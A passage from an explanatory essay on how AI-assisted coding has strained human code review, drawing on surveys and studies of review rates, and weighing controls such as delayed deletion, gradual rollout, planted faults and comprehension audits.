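| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

People at the company reviewed more than twice as many changes as before. But approvals without comments nearly tripled, and about nine times as many changes had no human review. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

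Some of this was company policy. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so no second person checked those changes.

The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge reached 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests with a written human comment, it was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company got faster because people commented on a smaller share of its changes, though those people were no faster than before.

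### Ten minutes for 61 lines

Suppose that a reviewer at this company spent 20 minutes on each pull request in early 2025, and that his weekly reviewing hours then stayed the same. (This time budget is an assumption, because the study didn't measure how long people spent reading.) When his load doubles, he has 10 minutes for each. Meanwhile, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61:

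35 lines in 20 minutes = 105 lines an hour

61 lines in 10 minutes = 366 lines an hour

The reviewer has to read about 3.5 times as fast, however many minutes he started with. In this example, his pace rises from well under the usual limit of 200 lines an hour to almost twice that. At 200 lines an hour, the new median change would take him 18 minutes.

A human reviewer can reduce the pressure by leaving some changes to the AI reviewer, as people at the company did. The load per reviewer rose about 1.6 times if we count only the pull requests that people reviewed. That leaves nearly 13 minutes for each pull request, which means reviewing about 290 lines an hour.

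He could also keep spending 20 minutes per review but review only half of the changes. In the earlier example, this roughly doubled the share of errors that got through.

Reviewers could also spend more time on review. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 34% of developers had allocated more time to code review to cope with the demands on their attention. The median respondent already spent 6 to 10 hours a week on it. At 20 minutes per pull request, a reviewer can get through 24 in eight hours, and 48 would take two full working days.

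The effect on errors at He's company depends on how many silent approvals followed a real check. At the earlier miss rates of 30% each for author and approver, and ignoring the AI reviewers, the share of errors getting through would have risen from about 11% in early 2025 to 16% by April 2026 if every silent approval followed a real check, and from 22% to 26% if none did. The uncertainty about silent approvals is therefore larger than the change over time. The AI reviewers presumably caught some of the errors that people no longer looked for.

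### What flat revert rates rule out

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined a little. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because careless reviewers merge changes too. The revert rate is better evidence, because engineers would have had to undo more changes if weaker review had let through many more that visibly broke the company's product.

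He and colleagues also checked what authors did after merging AI-written changes. Within a week, those authors opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than repairing their work.

This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but slower harm could easily escape both measures. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and finds it easier to undo the change than to write a fix. If our engineer deletes the old customer database on the 3rd of the month, the billing program fails on the last day, after the study's longest follow-up period of 14 days has ended. Reverting her edit would then create an empty database, so the problem would probably be repaired some other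 way. Code that works but is hard to maintain may never lead to a revert.

Rapid growth also lowers the revert rate, because reverts of last month's changes are counted against this month's larger total of pull requests. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times as people used AI more, compared with 2.1 times for new features. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones in AI-written code.

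The company was also unusually well placed to adopt AI, with many new repositories and no limit on spending for AI tools. Other companies may find it harder to produce so many changes, and they may handle review differently.

### Do open-source reviewers neglect agents' changes?

Duma and colleagues found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects had no recorded review. In projects where the sample included pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of people's. In the remaining projects, where the sample included only agents' pull requests, the figure was about 74%. The overall rate therefore depends more on which projects use agents than on how reviewers treat agents' pull requests.

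In the shared projects, people also helped review about 30% of both agents' and human authors' pull requests. But among pull requests that had any review, people reviewed 8% of the agents' without AI, compared with 25% of the human authors'.

About a quarter of the human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of those on human-written ones. Not counting these instructions and other automated commands, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent-written pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones. The researchers didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and they counted approvals without comments as no review.

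*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul et al., 2026) reported a much wider gap. Among merged pull requests that people had submitted with an AI agent's help, 79% had no comment or review from any other person, compared with about 20% of merged pull requests without an identified agent in the same projects and period. But only 1.3% of the pull requests that agents submitted from their own accounts went without a human response.

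These results may differ because of who counts as the author. If our engineer's agent opens a pull request under its own account, her comment on it counts as a response from another person. If she submits the same change under her own name, her reading doesn't count. In both cases she is the only person who has looked at it. The 1.3% therefore probably makes independent review look more common than it is.

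Gao's study also has the suspicious result that contributors who had written none of a project's existing code received the least scrutiny. About 87% of their merged AI-assisted pull requests had no outside response, and projects merged them after about four hours on average. Comparable contributors without an agent waited 3.7 days. Strangers to a project normally can't merge their own changes, so some of these contributors may have been established developers under another username. The researchers didn't link usernames belonging to the same person. They suggest that the AI-assisted changes may have been easy, but they didn't check this. The difference between 79% and 20% is too large to dismiss, but it isn't a good estimate of how much AI authorship reduces review.

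*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared merged pull requests from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects in early 2024, before coding agents were common, with those from late 2025 to mid-2026. People kept reviewing about 80% of the pull requests that had no detectable AI involvement. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted all contributors equally, so a minority of prolific contributors seems to account for it.

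Among the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in any one quarter, the rate of human review fell from about 50% to below 30%. It fell less, to about 40%, when the researchers followed only repositories that stayed active throughout. They selected the accounts by volume, whether or not there was evidence of AI use.

Even where the review rate held steady, human comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI and to 46% for the others. Regular contributors were submitting almost three times as much code, which suggests that the total number of human comments hardly fell and may have risen a little. People seem to write a fairly steady number of comments, however much code is submitted. The median reviewer at He's company fits this pattern, having kept commenting in about three reviews a month.

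Fewer comments per line may have causes other than less careful reading. AI tools may write longer code to do the same thing, and AI reviewers may clear up minor problems before a person looks. The researchers could also detect AI in only 17% of pull requests, and the true share was probably higher, so the comparison group probably included some AI-assisted changes.

### Why more comments can go with less review

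Some evidence suggests that reviewers check agents' changes more carefully than people's. After the order to double output, AI-written pull requests at He's company received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They were also no less likely to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code.

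Reviewers therefore don't seem to approve a change with little scrutiny just because an agent wrote it. But comparing changes from the same month can't reveal a decline in scrutiny that affects all of them. An AI-written change in April 2026 could have received slightly more comments than a human-written one that month, but fewer than a typical change a year earlier. The fall in commented reviews from 39% to 21% suggests that this happened.

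The 20% is also elapsed time, which includes hours when nobody is working on the pull request. He and colleagues, unlike Zhong's team, found no increase in the number of review rounds. They interpret the extra comments as greater engagement by reviewers, which is plausible, but AI-written changes may also have been harder in ways that their size doesn't show. By the end of the study, only about one pull request in ten lacked the AI label, and those may have been unusual.

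### How reviewers decide what to check

In Newman's survey, which had 2,590 usable responses, 56% of those asked said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said more often than before, and 19% said less often.

AI review tools did not clearly make review volume easier to handle. Developers who used AI for reviewing, or saw more AI comments, reported no less difficulty with volume. Those who had used it at all reported slightly more, perhaps because overloaded people are quicker to try it. Yet 68% said AI had made their reviewing faster. Both can be true if the extra changes took up more than the time saved. The survey can't show how developers would have managed without the tools, and only about 9% of the people invited gave usable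 responses.

Reviewers also ration their attention. Of those asked, 57% said they concentrate on selected parts of a pull request, and 41% said they take a first look to decide whether to review it in depth, wait or skip it. Some said they judge how risky it is (36%) or stick to a smaller part of the code (30%).

This works only if reviewers can tell where the danger is, and AI has removed some of the clues. One developer told Newman and colleagues that he used to read a reliable coworker's code less strictly, but now had to examine every pull request as if an intern had written it. In the survey, 49% said authors were unable to explain or justify a change more often than before, and 26% said less often. If an agent wrote the edit that deletes the old database, the engineer may have only the agent's assessment to offer when the approver asks why the edit is safe.

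Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. They reported stricter standards for AI:

| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| My own reasoning through the critical cases is what convinces me to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
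| Unclear ownership makes me pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

They also said they were less likely to treat test coverage as sufficient evidence, and gave higher priority to inspecting the tests, checking the surrounding context and running the code themselves. These are sensible ways to catch mistakes in code that looks correct, but they take longer than reading the changed lines. A reviewer whose time per change has halved can't do them for every change.

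Some changes therefore never reach that stage. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which apparently draws on the same survey, 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review. They were more willing to spend time on an AI-written pull request if it was limited in scope and came with a reason grounded in the project and evidence beyond automated tests. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. Without these, they were more likely to postpone the review, pass it to someone else or reject the change.

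Reviewers may not act the way they say they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Telling the developers that a person or an AI had written a revision made no statistically clear difference, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

Employees may also be less free to refuse changes than the open-source reviewers Rahman and colleagues mainly tried to recruit. Employees have to answer to the colleague who is waiting for the review, so they can't ignore a pull request as easily as a volunteer can ignore a stranger's. One developer in Newman's survey complained that people in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review". In the same survey, 42% said they felt pressure to review faster more often than before, and 13% said they felt it less often.

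## Which changes need two people, and how can approval be tested?

A company whose reviewers can't read every change should reserve their attention for changes that could do serious damage, are hard to undo, and can be judged from what the approver is shown. For other changes, an automated check or a slower release often gives better protection. The company also has to test the approvals it keeps to find out whether they stop bad changes.

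### What to ask about a change

A mistake that an engineer can reverse in a minute does little harm unless the harm happens within that minute. Some mistakes can't be reversed, such as destroying the only copy of something. The size of the possible damage matters too, because an irreversible change to a test system may hurt nobody.

Harm that spreads fast leaves no time to react. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had global outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cloudflare's internal system delivered new settings worldwide within seconds, so faulty ones quickly reached hundreds of data centres. Harm can also appear late. If deleting the old customer database breaks month-end billing, monitoring may not detect the problem for weeks, so someone has to find it before the deletion.

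Finally, can the approver judge the change's effect from the information shown? An approver who sees only a database's name can't, but might if they also saw which programs had connected to it.

| Change | Can it be undone? | When would harm show? | Can an approver judge it? | Sensible control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the old customer database | Only from a backup | Up to a month later | Yes, with connection logs | Delayed deletion and a second person |
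| Deleting its last backup | No | When someone needs it | Yes, with a record of what it holds | A second person |
| Labelling 200 servers | Yes | Probably never | Yes, but a program does it better | A rule that blocks any deletion |
| Sending new settings to every data centre | Yes | Within minutes | Often not, if the fault appears only on live traffic | Gradual rollout and automatic rollback |
| Making an account an administrator | Yes, but a thief may act first | Perhaps never | Yes, by phoning the account's owner | A second person |

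Companies bound by stricter rules, such as most EU financial firms, have less choice about which changes to approve.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose a wrong deletion could cost the company $5 million, and one request in 2,000 is wrong. The expected loss is $2,500 per request. An approver who catches 40% of errors saves $1,000 of that. If he spends 40 minutes on each request and his time costs $60 an hour, each review costs $40.

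A routine change might cost $2,000 if it goes wrong, and go wrong once in 50 times. Its expected loss is only $40, although it fails far more often. The same approver saves $16, so a 40-minute check wastes money. (All these figures are invented.)

| Share of errors the approver catches | Saved per deletion | Saved per routine change |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1,000 | $16 |
| 10% | $250 | $4 |
| 1.6% | $40 | $0.64 |
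| 0% | $0 | $0 |

Approval of the deletion pays for itself if the approver catches more than 1.6% of errors, but an approver who never looks catches none. His approvals take almost no time, so they cost the company little in wages. The danger is that managers think they have $1,000 worth of protection on each deletion and perhaps spend less on backups because of it.

Few companies know their error rates this well. A company that has made 2,000 deletions without a mishap could still plausibly have a true error rate of one in 670. But a rough estimate is enough. If reviewers catch 40% of errors, requiring approval for deletions is worthwhile if more than one in 50,000 is wrong, while a 40-minute check of routine changes is worthwhile only if more than one in 20 is wrong.

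A shorter check can make review worth its cost for routine work. If a seven-minute check caught 40% of the errors in a short change, it would cost $7 and save $16. Review also spreads knowledge, which this calculation leaves out.

Approving routine changes may also leave approvers with less attention for deletions. If an approver overwhelmed by small changes catches only 10% of bad deletions but would catch 40% with fewer requests, reducing his requests is worth $750 per deletion, as much as he saves by approving about 47 routine changes. Nobody has shown that approvers catch this many more bad deletions when they have less to approve.

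The calculation covers only mistakes. A saboteur picks the most harmful action available, and a thief may start with a change that would do almost no harm if made by mistake, such as adding an administrator. Changes to permissions, backups and protective controls, including the approval rule itself, therefore need a second person even where mistakes would do little harm.

### Controls that don't need an approver

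In a gradual rollout, a change reaches a few machines or customers first and spreads only if they keep working. After its outages, Cloudflare built a tool called Snapstone that releases most internal settings this way, monitors the network's health and reverses changes that cause trouble. Updates to the software that runs customers' own programs now go out in waves, starting with non-paying customers. The company started more than 50 such releases in one week. It says the change behind the November outage would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the fault. This is a prediction, but it is believable because the original fault quickly became apparent.

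AWS similarly avoids changing more than one of a region's separate groups of data centres at once. It also recommends feature flags, switches that let engineers install new code without turning it on, and turn it off later if it causes problems. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* warns against releasing changes back to back without "bake time", a waiting period in which faults can appear.

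These safeguards don't help much with deleting the old database. A day of bake time won't reveal a program that uses it once a month, and rollback won't restore the deleted data. Rollback can also do harm when engineers have misunderstood the fault, as happened at Knight Capital.

Delayed deletion suits this case better. The company first cuts off access to the database but keeps the data for 35 days, long enough to include a month-end. If billing fails, an engineer restores access. Atlassian adopted recoverable deletion after its script deleted 883 sites. If a delay let the company recover from 95% of wrong deletions at no cost, the expected loss in the example would fall from $2,500 to $125, and approval would save only $50 while taking $40 of the approver's time. The company could then reasonably drop approval for ordinary deletions but require it for shortening the delay.

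Fixed policy rules catch known mistakes every time, if a program can recognise them. Cloudflare's "Codex" of engineering standards includes a ban on a particular shortcut that makes a program crash instead of handling an error. An AI reviewer checks all code against the rules, and any apparent violation requires extra review by people. This is a sensible way to choose which code gets more human attention. Cloudflare says the rules would have prevented both outages, but its engineers already knew the causes when they made that claim. The company doesn't report how many violations the AI reviewer misses.

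| Control | What it can stop that an approver often misses | What an approver can stop that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual rollout | Faults that appear only on live systems | Harm that shows after the rollout has finished |
| Automatic rollback | Damage that continues until someone reacts | Lost data, leaked data and completed payments |
| Delayed deletion | Hidden dependencies that surface during the delay | Immediate loss of service, and theft of data before the deletion |
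| Policy rules | Known mistakes buried in a long change | A permitted action on the wrong target |

### What developers say helps

Newman and colleagues conducted their survey in July and August 2026. About 640 developers said which measures other than AI tools they had used or seen against review problems, and which two had helped most.

| Measure | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
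|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers what the author intended | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Have managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Request review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| Block very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% |
| Assign more people or hours | 31% | 11% |
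| Provide training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| Discuss review norms in meetings or messages | 22% | 3% |

The researchers note that these opinions about what helped don't demonstrate effectiveness. The ranking also favours common measures. Few developers had seen training sessions, but most of that group apparently ranked them in their top two.

The most popular measure reduces the number of errors that reach the approver, but it doesn't make him more likely to catch the rest. The next two measures could. A statement of intent gives him something to compare with the plan, and a note that billing reads from the old database would expose the mistake. However, a person should write the statement, because AI tools can evidently supply a full description of a change that its author doesn't understand. Although 47% of developers said that descriptions lacked necessary context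 less often than before, and only 20% said more often, many also found authors less able to explain their changes.

### Planting faults

The most direct way to test approval is to submit changes with known faults and count how many the approvers reject. Researchers have planted bugs in code-review experiments, but the largest body of measurements comes from airport security screening.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners get little practice or feedback because real bombs and guns are so rare in baggage, and that people miss rare things more often. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into the images of passengers' bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, she examines the image again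 without it; otherwise, someone inspects the bag.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines planted an image in 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Reaching 0.9, the ideal when a score affects someone's job, took between 357 and 728 images per screener.

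Screeners who scored better on planted images also did better in covert tests with real objects. Across 1,184 tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint, screeners found the items 79% of the time. Scores on planted images were higher than that, so a company shouldn't assume that approvers who catch 90% of planted faults catch 90% of real ones.

Buser and colleagues describe several side effects and weaknesses:

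- **False reassurance.** A screener who learns that a suspicious item wasn't planted may assume that the bag is safe.
- **Familiarity.** Hit rates rose over the four years, perhaps partly because screeners had come to know the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of them a year.
- **Ceiling effect.** Once the average hit rate neared 90%, the scores no longer separated people well.
- **Artificial images.** In an earlier study, screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic.

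The data also contained no usable count of false alarms.

Planting faults may improve detection as well as measure it, but only for the kinds of fault planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, adding planted targets with feedback raised the share of other targets found from 68% to 76%, with no significant change in false alarms. In two of the first three experiments, students also took 6% to 8% longer to decide that no target was there. In another experiment, students looked for two letters but the researchers planted only one, and detection of the other didn't improve. If a company plants only misspelt database names, its approvers might therefore learn to look for those but still miss hidden dependencies.

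Becker and colleagues also list failed attempts, from earlier experiments, to stop people from missing rare targets. Making people wait before they could answer didn't eliminate the problem, and neither did showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. A compulsory delay on the "approve" button therefore seems unlikely to be enough.

For production changes, the deployment program must refuse every planted fault, even if someone approves it. The company should also wait before telling approvers which changes were tests. Otherwise, an approver who objects to a real change might drop the objection on learning that it wasn't a test. Most teams can't score approvers individually, because each approver sees too few planted faults. An approver who did four reviews a week, the median at Google in the study of 2014 to 2016, would take more than 16 years to see 100 planted faults at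 the airport's planting rate. But the company can combine everyone's results. If approvers stop 40 of 100 planted faults, the true catch rate for such faults is probably between 30% and 50%, which is precise enough for the calculation about deletions.

### Asking people to explain a change

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits for AI companies' own research, where AI now writes most of the code. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice, so they have little time to cram. In a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, those people would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI tools to find and display things, but not to answer questions.

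The auditors grade the group's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For every important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer adequately. A failure stops any release that depends on the work until the group has fixed the gap, and repeated failures can suspend a whole unit's right to release. Individuals face no discipline, which should make them less inclined to bluff.

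If people would fail an audit on a quarter of the work, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. With two auditors and two contributors at each meeting, 17 audits could take about 100 working hours, plus preparation.

In an audit of this kind, the auditor could ask the engineer and her approver which programs used the old database and how they found out. An approver who never checked would have trouble answering. But people can understand their work well and still share a false belief, as at Citibank, so the auditor needs to check the answers against other evidence.

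Bodkin and colleagues also expect audits to make staff more careful, and cite research by Mosier and others on accountability. That support is weak, because telling pilots they were accountable didn't significantly change their performance. Asking people about their own work might have more effect, but nobody knows yet. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no real-world record and that its grading rules are immature. They want to start with a pilot at an AI company and leave larger-scale software engineering for later research.

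### Reviewing a sample again

A company can also give a second group of reviewers a random sample of changes as first submitted, with the first approver's comments and decision hidden. This takes more time than planting faults, but it uses real errors.

Suppose that the second reviewers find 15 faulty changes in the sample, and that the original approvers had stopped six of them. The approvers' estimated catch rate is 6 out of 15, or 40%. If they had stopped 12 faulty changes altogether, the sample probably contained about 30, of which nine got past both groups:

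12 × 15 / 6 = 30

This method assumes that the two groups miss errors independently. They usually don't, so the estimated catch rate tends to be too high. In the earlier example, where reviewers miss 10% of easy errors and 50% of hard ones, the true catch rate is 70%, but this method would estimate it at about 76%.

Both groups will miss an error that nobody can see in the pull request, and the estimate doesn't include such errors. The second reviewers should therefore get more time than the first and better evidence, such as connection logs. There is little evidence from hospitals on how well blind checking works, since nurses seldom do it. Some companies may already review samples this way, or plant faults, without publishing the results. For reversible changes, the second review can wait until after the release, but for deletions it should happen while someone can still recover the data.
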